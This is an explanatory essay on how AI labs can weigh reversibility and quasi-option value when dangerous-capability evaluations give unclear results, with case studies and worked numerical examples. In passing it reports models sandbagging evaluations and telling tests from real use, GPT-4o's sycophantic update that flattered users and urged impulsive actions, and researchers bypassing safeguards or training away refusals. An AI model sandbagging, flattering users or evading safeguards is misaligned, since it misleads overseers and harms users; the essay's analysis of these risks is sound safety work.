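# Valuing reversibility when AI labs act on early dangerous-capability test results

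## What must a lab decide when a dangerous-capability test gives an unclear result?

In August 2026, OpenAI had a few days of test results on its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the results were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It had not confirmed that level either, and had to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

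AI labs face this problem with their frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These models can write, program, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with software tools. Many of their skills can be used for harm as well as good. For example, a model that can find security flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes several companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

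### What the tests measure, and when

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research by automating it as the harms that most often concern developers. Some tests are sets of expert-level questions. In others, the model works as an agent, for example by trying to break into a practice computer network. A few are trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help.

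All of these measure ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that ability alone is not enough to establish risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to estimate one from the other. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what those people could already do without it, and whether its safeguards hold.

Developers typically test during training, before release and after release. Training changes what a model can do, so an early result goes out of date. But waiting until just before release would be too late for some dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model that takes unauthorised actions, and the latter kind of harm can happen while the model is still inside the company. After release, users find new tools and methods that make the same model more capable.

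Developers turn test results into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. The two main kinds are security safeguards, which protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, and deployment safeguards, which prevent misuse by people with access. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and checking who the users are.

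Strong safeguards take time to build, so a developer wants notice before a model reaches the capability threshold. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented Google DeepMind's first framework, describes "early warning evaluations" for this purpose. The developer sets an alert threshold, which is a test result below the capability threshold, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. A model that scores inside the buffer has set off the alert, but it may or may not be dangerous.

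### Why a result can be unclear

A test result is unclear when it neither shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold nor rules it out. This happens partly because a model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses six runs per task to estimate the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes half the time. Six runs are too few to reliably detect a rare success. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, it has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of failing all six runs and appearing unable to do the task. An attacker who can make fifty independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

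Pooling many tasks reduces the noise, but only up to a point. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR (2026) estimated that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction. Using other reasonable statistical curves lowers the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. The noise is worst at the top of the scale, where a developer most needs an answer, because the tasks can't show the limits of a model that solves nearly all the hard ones. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

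A result can also be unclear because the test doesn't measure the harm directly. Testers can't have someone build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks, which can give conflicting results. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026) in a post on lessons from biology trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5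 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result does not rule out danger. The main comparison rests on only nine people who succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. And the models date from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about those of late 2026. Trials on a computer are easier to run, but they involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), one such trial, had 57 novices, of whom 47 typically completed one task each.

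A low score may also mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Drawing this out, which the field calls elicitation, takes good prompts, suitable tools and plenty of computing time. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may allow fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and that small changes in a prompt can shift the result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside testers also often get limited access and information, and little time. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on evaluations than elsewhere ("sandbagging"), and report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

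These failures all hide ability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk. Some errors instead overstate ability, as when a model has seen the answers during training. After Astra got a perfect score on an older benchmark, OpenAI worried that this had happened and retested it on 20 recently disclosed software flaws.

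When tests can't give a clear answer, developers rely on expert judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests for automated research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. That is a small group, and its members may interpret the same evidence differently. More evidence can reduce disagreement among experts. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after the forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. It is hard to tell how much of that change came from the data and how much from people moving towards the group's view.

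Even perfect tests would not settle every case, because a definition can be too vague to apply. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. If a model broke into three such systems and failed on thirty, two careful readers could disagree about whether it had reached that level, because the definition gives no number for "many" and no standard for "hardened". Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. But extra testing cannot always resolve an unclear result, because more runs reduce noise without fixing a vague threshold or a poor proxy.

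### Misses and false alarms

A test can be wrong by passing a dangerous model, which is a miss, or by flagging a safe one, which is a false alarm.

| | Test flags the model | Test passes the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is dangerous** | Correct warning | Miss: the developer releases it without the safeguards it needs |
| **Model is safe** | False alarm: the developer delays or restricts it for nothing | Correct pass |

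If a developer lowers the score at which a given test triggers an alert, it will catch more dangerous models but also delay more safe ones, and raising the score does the reverse. A better test reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, but it takes time to build and run, and METR's evaluations already take at least one to two weeks.

A false alarm and a missed danger cause different kinds of harm. After a false alarm, customers wait, security teams go without a tool they could have used, and the developer loses income and perhaps its lead. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that strong safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access. A missed danger may lead to a successful attack on a hospital network or something worse, but it may also cause no harm if no one with bad intentions finds the ability in time.

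After an unclear result, the developer still has to decide promptly whether to treat the model as dangerous, which risks a false alarm, or as safe, which risks missing a real danger.

### The possible responses

The choice is wider than "stop" or "go". A developer with an unclear result can:

- carry on, which means continuing with its plans as if the test had passed the model;
- test more, with further runs, harder tasks, better elicitation or outside testers;
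- add safeguards, such as stronger protection of the weights or filters on the model's answers;
- limit internal use, by cutting down which staff may run the model and which tools and networks it can reach inside the company;
- pause training, so that the model gains no new abilities for the time being;
- delay release, while training and internal work may continue;
- restrict access, by letting in only selected users or switching on only some of the model's functions;
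- announce the finding to the public, to governments or to other developers;
- release the model fully, so that any customer can use it through the developer's own service, where the developer can still watch for misuse and change the safeguards;
- publish the weights, so that anyone can copy the model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

People use "pause" to mean a temporary stop to training, internal use or release, which are different decisions. A company can halt training and keep selling its existing models, or postpone a launch while its own engineers use the new model every day. Limits on internal use matter more as models grow more capable, so OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the company's monitoring and containment work to every stage of training.

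A developer can combine most of these responses. In August 2026 OpenAI announced its finding, tightened security, paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of the new controls, and arranged for more testing. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it was preparing a release with restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. A developer can also take the steps in sequence, starting with a few trusted users and adding more as evidence comes in.

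When a dangerous-capability test gives an unclear result, a lab must decide how much weight to give to whether it can undo each step it might take. The order of the steps matters because some rule out others. A company that delays a release by a month loses that month but can still release the model afterward, whereas it cannot recall copies of published weights, whatever later tests show. This seems to be a reason to prefer reversible steps when better evidence may be only weeks away. But waiting has drawbacks, the better evidence may never come, and the model may turn out to have been safe all along.

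## Which of a lab's responses can be undone, and at what cost?

A lab can end a pause with a single decision, but it cannot recover the weeks it spent waiting. It can switch off a model within hours, but it cannot retrieve an attack program that the model wrote for someone the day before. It therefore helps to ask whether the lab can withdraw each step, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how long undoing them would take and what it would cost.

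Environmental scientists have used the word "irreversible" for decades, often loosely. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 articles that rely on the idea and found that only a quarter defined it. Some researchers call a change irreversible when nothing could ever reverse it, as with extinction. Others mean that reversal would take longer than people can wait. A lab can face either situation. Once it publishes a model, nobody can delete every copy. A flaw in hospital software can be fixed, but the fix comes too late if it takes six months and an attacker needs only a week.

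Most actions are neither easy nor impossible to undo. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. Where an action falls depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how well a substitute can replace what people lost. Effects can also fade on their own. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) gives the example of advocates who bring an issue to politicians' attention and later regret it. Once they stop, other business may push the issue off the agenda, or the issue might have become prominent by then even without them.

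### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse because the developer cannot recall the copies. It also cannot see how people use those copies, strengthen the safeguards in them, or cut off a user who turns out to be planning an attack.

In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages, which left it able to stop before each new stage even though it could not undo the earlier ones. In February it published a small version and withheld the full one out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the case is now mainly of historical interest. With any model, though, good experience with a small version provides little evidence about abilities that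 only the larger version has.

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that GPT-2 was OpenAI's last open model for years. The company planned to publish the next one in mid-July 2025. On July 11 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as adding, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning retired. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, so the extra testing delayed the release by about three weeks.

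The company also published a paper on its worst-case tests, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could modify the model but not build one like it. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its abilities intact. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

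Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below "High", the level under Critical in its framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another published model already scored at or near the same level.

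Wallace and colleagues gave that last comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can't meaningfully intervene after publishing a model's weights. This seems reasonable. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm, even though the release is permanent. But the tests could measure only the capabilities that OpenAI's techniques elicited in the summer of 2025, and people can apply better techniques to the same weights for years.

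The copies are permanent, but the extra danger from them may fade, because an old model gives attackers less of an advantage as stronger models appear and defenders repair the flaws it can find. The danger will probably fade faster for software flaws, which defenders can patch, than for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes much longer than a patch.

### Models on the developer's own computers

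A developer that hosts a model on its own service can change the model or switch it off. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2025 and 2026, with different consequences.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model's test scores and a trial with a small number of users looked good. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

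That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days meant a very large number of conversations. The rollback also could not help anyone who had, for example, already quit a job with the model's encouragement.

Four months later OpenAI had to reverse a withdrawal. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it retired GPT-4o from its consumer apps, which Willison (2025) called a big surprise in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. On August 12 Altman announced that GPT-4o was back (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints*, 2025).

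The protest showed how much some people depended on GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the days around the model's removal. About 13% described reliance on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called the loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weaker evidence of how many people missed the model than of what they missed about it.

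OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had improved the personality of newer models in response to the complaints. In Verbruggen's terms, it was offering a substitute, but not everyone accepted it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before the retirement date. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from the campaign and concluded that a technical successor does not necessarily replace the old model for its users. Outside programmers can't get the final GPT-4o back either, because the latest fixed version OpenAI offers them dates from November 2024.

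OpenAI removed GPT-4o for reasons other than a dangerous-capability test, but a lab that had to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons would face the same kind of users. The longer the model had been available, the more of them would have built their work around it. Withdrawing it would therefore disrupt more people, even though switching it off would take about as much technical work as before. A lab that counts on being able to withdraw a model later should account for the pressure it will face to keep the model running.

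In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model. The company had released two versions on June 9: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for selected partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

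The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, but Anthropic still trained a new filter. The government let Mythos 5 return to a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

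Anthropic acted on the order the day it arrived, but Fable 5's users waited 19 days to get the model back. A lab that suspends a model voluntarily can resume when it likes, but Anthropic needed the government's consent. The market returned only roughly to where it stood before the order, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that it had returned there. The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models.

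Withdrawing a model stops new requests but does not remove what users have already obtained. A customer may have saved working attack code or a laboratory procedure, and may have passed it on. Another developer may have used the model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data, partly so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. With such records, a company may be able to identify an attacker or warn a victim in time, but if the attack has already happened, the company can at most help limit the damage.

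### Training, internal use and pauses

Continuing to train a model may be impossible to fully undo, even before the model is released, because training creates weights that can be stolen. A thief who copies them can run and alter the model much as if the lab had published it, and the lab may not know. The lab can delete its own copy and lose what it spent on training, but it can't delete the stolen one. How reversible training is therefore depends on the lab's security. A lab that doubts it could protect a more dangerous model from theft has reason to stop training before it creates one.

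Internal use can also cause harm that the lab cannot undo. Engineers who let a model work as an agent often give it tools, passwords and a network connection. If the model breaks into another organisation's systems, the engineers can disconnect it at once, but the other organisation still has to repair its systems, and any leaked data cannot be made secret again. Delaying the public release does not prevent this.

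A lab can easily end a pause, and if it stopped training, it can resume from a saved copy of the model, but it cannot recover the time. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a plan to drill for oil in Alaska. If the project starts five years late, the oil arrives late too, and that is a permanent loss. Often, delaying a model only means that users get its benefits later. But a delay can also allow harm that a later release cannot undo. For example, a hospital's security team might have used the model in June to find a flaw that thieves exploit in July to steal patients' records.

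The table applies the three questions to the responses open to a lab after an unclear result. Announcing a finding is hard to reverse because people can't unlearn it.

| Response | Can the lab withdraw it? | What may remain afterwards | Time and cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with training or internal use | Yes, by stopping and deleting the weights | Stolen copies; harm the model did outside the company | Quick to stop; deletion wastes the cost of training |
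| Test more | Yes | Lost time | Little to undo |
| Add safeguards | Yes | Work lost to wrongly blocked requests | Low for a filter, higher for security equipment |
| Limit internal use | Yes | Slower research in the meantime | Low |
| Pause training | Yes | Lost time; costs of idle staff and computers | Low if the lab kept a saved copy |
| Delay release | Yes | Benefits that users missed; harms the model would have prevented | Low at first, higher if customers or staff leave |
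| Restrict access | Yes, by widening or ending it | Outputs that selected users hold; benefits that others missed | Low, unless the lab needs someone else's consent |
| Announce the finding | No, though the lab can correct it | Public knowledge of the finding | A correction may not reach everyone |
| Release fully on its own service | Yes | Saved outputs, dependence and completed harms | Hours or days to switch off; the cost to users grows with use |
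| Publish the weights | No | Every copy | Impossible once others hold copies |

### The objection that everything is irreversible

Every response in the table has some effect that can't be undone, which may suggest that advice to prefer reversible responses can't help a lab choose. Sunstein himself raises this objection, arguing that time runs in one direction, so every loss is in a sense irreversible. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. Likewise, a lab that delays a release by a month can't get back the month in which the model would have been available.

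Whether an act can be undone depends partly on how narrowly one describes it. Nobody can undo "releasing Fable 5 on June 9", but Anthropic did undo "making Fable 5 available". Sunstein suggests asking at what cost someone could restore the earlier situation, which makes reversibility a matter of degree. A permanent change calls for caution only if it is also for the worse and large enough to matter, which is why nobody takes special precautions against losing a wisdom tooth.

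A lab most needs to be able to restore its valuable later choices. A company that delays a release to run more tests and a company that publishes the weights both lose something permanently. But if the tests show that the model is dangerous, only the company that delayed can still restrict access, add safeguards or abandon the model. Keeping such choices open is worth more when a lab expects to learn more, and economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

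Deaths and other completed harms need separate treatment, because a lab could easily count their permanence twice. A death is worse than an illness partly because nobody can undo it, so a lab that has already included permanence in the severity of the harm should not add a further penalty for irreversibility. It still has to consider whether a step would leave it able to prevent more deaths once it knew about the danger.

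Considering how hard it is to restore choices does not always favour delay. Sunstein observes that precautions in environmental policy can have lasting costs and risks of their own: "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." One of his examples is a switch from fossil fuels to nuclear power. A month's delay probably leaves a lab's later choices almost intact, but a long delay may not. MichaelA points out that some opportunities come only once, and that the benefits of a good action often shrink while people wait. After a year's delay, a lab could still release its model, but its intended customers might have switched to another one.

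## Why can waiting be worth more than a release that looks beneficial?

A lab that delays a release gives up the benefits the release would have brought in the meantime, but it can decide later with better evidence. Economists worked out in the 1970s when this trade is worth making, using examples about land use. Arrow and Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when it can't be restored afterwards (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974). Henry separately studied a planned ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974). All three economists found the same flaw in the usual way of comparing costs and benefits.

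### How averages mislead

An analyst who doesn't know what a forest will be worth in twenty years usually averages its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and compares the result with the value of the road. Arrow and Fisher quoted the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of chance as if it were certain. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages choose irreversible projects too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, attributes using averages this way to "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

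An average is good enough if the planner must decide today, but it misleads a planner who can wait and expects to learn more. Suppose the forest may contain a valuable medicinal plant, and researchers will know within a few years. Waiting lets the planner keep the forest if the plant is there and build the road if it isn't, a choice the planner loses by building the road now.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the size of this effect in a partly hypothetical example. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped it would lead to a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann imagined having to decide, before the discovery, whether to develop the land, with a 25% chance that preserving it would bring any such benefit. On average, developing the land was worth $3.1 billion in the later period and preserving it only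 $0.76 billion, but the chance to learn before deciding was still worth $0.33 billion. A planner should therefore develop at once only if that would bring at least $0.33 billion more in the first period than preservation would, whereas a planner who relied on averages would develop for any first-period gain.

### The decision in symbols

The simplest version has two periods and a yes-or-no choice. The decision-maker can act in the first period, in the second, or never, and cannot reverse the action. The decision-maker learns the uncertain fact between the two periods. Fisher and Hanemann assume the fact comes to light whether or not anyone acts, as when botanists study a plant while the planner waits. Some facts about an AI model emerge only once people use it, which weakens the case for waiting.

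Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a general form, which the following notation simplifies. Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 if the decision-maker has acted by the first or second period, and 0 otherwise. Because the action is irreversible, x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. The uncertain fact is θ, the value gained in the first period is u₁(x₁), and the value gained in the second is u₂(x₁, x₂, θ). E[ ] stands for the probability-weighted average over the possible values of θ. Then:

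- acting now is worth N = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)];
- waiting without learning is worth W = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]};
- waiting and learning θ is worth L = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}].

W and L contain the same terms in a different order. In W, the decision-maker averages over the possible facts and then picks the option with the better average. In L, the decision-maker learns the fact and then picks the better option for it, so the average comes last. L is never lower than W, because a decision-maker who learns the fact can always ignore it (a case of Jensen's inequality). An analyst who works with averages compares N with W, but someone who expects to learn the fact should compare N with L.

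### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a lab's tests give an unclear result, and the lab puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 20%. The numbers in this example are illustrative and the units are arbitrary. Full release brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If the model is dangerous, releasing it also causes a one-time harm of 80 that withdrawing the model later would not undo. If the lab waits, it will know for certain by the second period whether the model is dangerous. Real tests are less reliable, which lowers the value of waiting for them.

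Releasing now brings 20 in benefits over the two periods, minus an average harm of 0.2 × 80 = 16. It is worth 4.

If the lab waits and learns nothing, only one period of benefit remains, but the average harm is still 16. A later release would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the lab would not release, and waiting would be worth 0.

If the lab waits and learns that the model is safe, which has an 80% chance, it releases the model and gains 10. If it learns that the model is unsafe, it withholds the model and gains nothing. Waiting and learning is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

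Release looks beneficial because its average value is 4, but waiting is worth 8. Waiting reduces the average benefit from 20 to 8, a loss of 12, but it also avoids an average harm of 16, which leaves the lab better off by 4.

### What learning adds and what delay costs

That gain of 4 is the benefit from learning minus the loss from delay. The benefit from learning, called quasi-option value, is the amount by which expected learning raises the value of waiting. Here it is L − W = 8 − 0 = 8. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, compares quasi-option value with the value of information in the whole decision.

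Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, separate out the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delaying the action when nothing will be learned in the meantime. Here it is W − N = 0 − 4 = −4. Adding this to L − W = 8 − 0 = 8 cancels W and leaves the full gain from waiting, L − N = 8 − 4 = 4.

Quasi-option value can't be negative, because L is never lower than W, but the full gain from waiting can be negative if the losses from delay are large enough. Confusing the two can lead to a wrong decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this confusion in a paper by the economist Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value might be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that a step may be right even though it is irreversible.

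Suppose better early tests had put the chance of danger at 5%. Releasing now would be worth 20 − 4 = 16. Waiting would be worth 6 without learning and 9.5 with it, so the quasi-option value would be 3.5. The lab should still release now, because delay would reduce the value of release by 10.

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used a related measure, which is how much a company gains from being able to postpone an investment, compared with having to invest now or never. If never acting is worth 0, as in the release example, their option value is max{N, L} − max{N, 0}. For the lab with a 20% chance of danger, it is 8 − 4 = 4.

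Quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the decision-maker has chosen to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much being able to wait improves on the best choice available otherwise, after subtracting what is lost by delaying. Economists disagreed for some years about how the two relate. Fisher argued that they were equivalent, Mensink and Requate found flaws in the proof, and Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, looked for the conditions under which they coincide. Traeger then derived a general relation between them.

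The table works out both measures for three probabilities of danger.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | 5% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now (N) | 16 | 4 | −4 |
| Wait without learning (W) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn (L) | 9.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Quasi-option value (L − W) | 3.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Pure postponement value (W − N) | −10 | −4 | 4 |
| Gain from waiting over releasing now (L − N) | −6.5 | 4 | 11 |
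| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 0 | 4 | 7 |

With a 30% chance of danger, waiting is worth 11 more than releasing now. But a lab that had to decide now or never would not release the model, so it would avoid the loss of 4 anyway. The chance to wait therefore adds only 7, and the two option values happen to be equal.

Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives the simpler rule, which is to wait if the value is positive. Traeger recommends the other approach for someone who wants to see the trade-off, because it shows the gain from learning and the loss from delay separately. This seems more useful to a lab, because its safety team can judge how informative the next tests will be and its product team can judge how much the lab would lose from a month's delay.

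On these numbers, releasing now is worth more than never releasing if the chance of danger is below 25%. But waiting for the answer is better than either once the chance exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. Between those figures, a lab that relied on averages would release a model it should hold back for testing.

### What the lab should pay for the test

In the example, the test is worth at most 4 to the lab, even though the quasi-option value is 8. Without the test, the lab would release now and get 4. With the test, it can get 8. Fisher and Hanemann explain that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, so it assumes that the lab would wait even without the test.

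Quasi-option value is a correction for people who would otherwise rely on averages, so a lab also should not add it to a calculation that already allows for learning. The value of 8 for waiting already includes it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues on this point: a decision-maker who has compared the full sequences of choices does not need to calculate quasi-option value.

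The correction may also matter less than the estimates used in the calculation. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forest in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world. With few such studies, it is hard to know how general this is. The decision in the release example also depends on the estimate of harm. If the harm were 40 instead of 80, releasing now would be worth 12 and waiting would still be worth 8, so the lab should release. Calculating quasi-option value more carefully would not settle the decision for a lab that doesn't know whether the harm would be 40 or 80.

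### When waiting has no such value

Quasi-option value is zero unless the lab can delay the decision, information will arrive, and that information could change what the lab does.

Suppose the model's only customer will sign a contract this month or not at all. Waiting then means never releasing, which is worth 0 whether or not the lab later finds out that the model was safe, so L and W are equal. Releasing now is worth 4, so it is the better choice.

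Or suppose no information will arrive. The lab may have planned more runs of a test that can't measure the danger, or its threshold may be too vague for any result to settle its doubt. It can still postpone the release, but it will know no more in the second period than in the first. L falls from 8 to 0, the same as W, and a lab that waits gives up the 4 it could have had. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

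Test results may also make no difference to the lab's decision. If the harm were only 8, even a dangerous model would be worth releasing in the second period, since it would bring a benefit of 10. The lab would release the model whatever the test showed, so waiting would be worth 8.4 with or without the test, compared with 18.4 for releasing now. Similarly, if a lab's managers have already decided to launch on a certain date whatever the tests show, the lab gains nothing from waiting for the results, however good the tests are.

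Fisher points out that being able to postpone a decision and learning more in the meantime are each useful only in combination with the other. A lab that delays a release should therefore be able to say which result it is waiting for, when it will have it, and what it would do differently if the result were bad.

For waiting to be worth more, the release must also be hard to reverse. Suppose instead that attackers would need a full period to do any damage, and that the lab could prevent all of it by switching the model off before the second period. Releasing now and keeping the model running only if it proved safe would be worth 10 + 8 = 18, compared with 8 for waiting. The lab would learn just as much either way, so the prospect of learning more would be no reason to delay. A model on the developer's own service comes closer to this case than published weights do, but only for harms that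 take longer to happen than the lab takes to notice them.

Even when all the conditions hold, the result may not apply to a lab that can release a model to some users and not others. Fisher and Hanemann proved it for a choice between full development and none, and Hanemann found that some conclusions about option value change when a planner can develop part of the land.

### Risk aversion and precaution

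The lab in the example does not have to dislike risk to prefer waiting. The example compares ordinary averages, so even a lab that was indifferent between a certain gain of 4 and a gamble worth 4 on average would wait. A lab that disliked risk would have a further reason to wait, because releasing now leads to either 20 or −60, while the worst result of waiting is 0.

Fisher explains that he and Arrow chose the name "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for something else. That other value arises from people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative.

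Quasi-option value also differs from the precautionary principle. According to Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle*, the version in international treaties and some national laws suggests that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. Both ideas can lead a lab to hold back a model that may be dangerous. But quasi-option value is zero when nobody expects to learn anything, whereas a general rule of precaution would still apply. In the example with a 5% chance of danger, the lab should release the model even though learning has some value.

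Quasi-option value can even count against a preventive measure, if the measure is irreversible. Deleting a lab's only copy of the model on a 20% suspicion would certainly prevent the harm, but would be worth 0. Keeping the model unreleased until the tests were finished would be worth 8, as long as nobody stole it. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a country can't recover money spent on emissions controls, but the warming that continues while it waits may be irreversible too.

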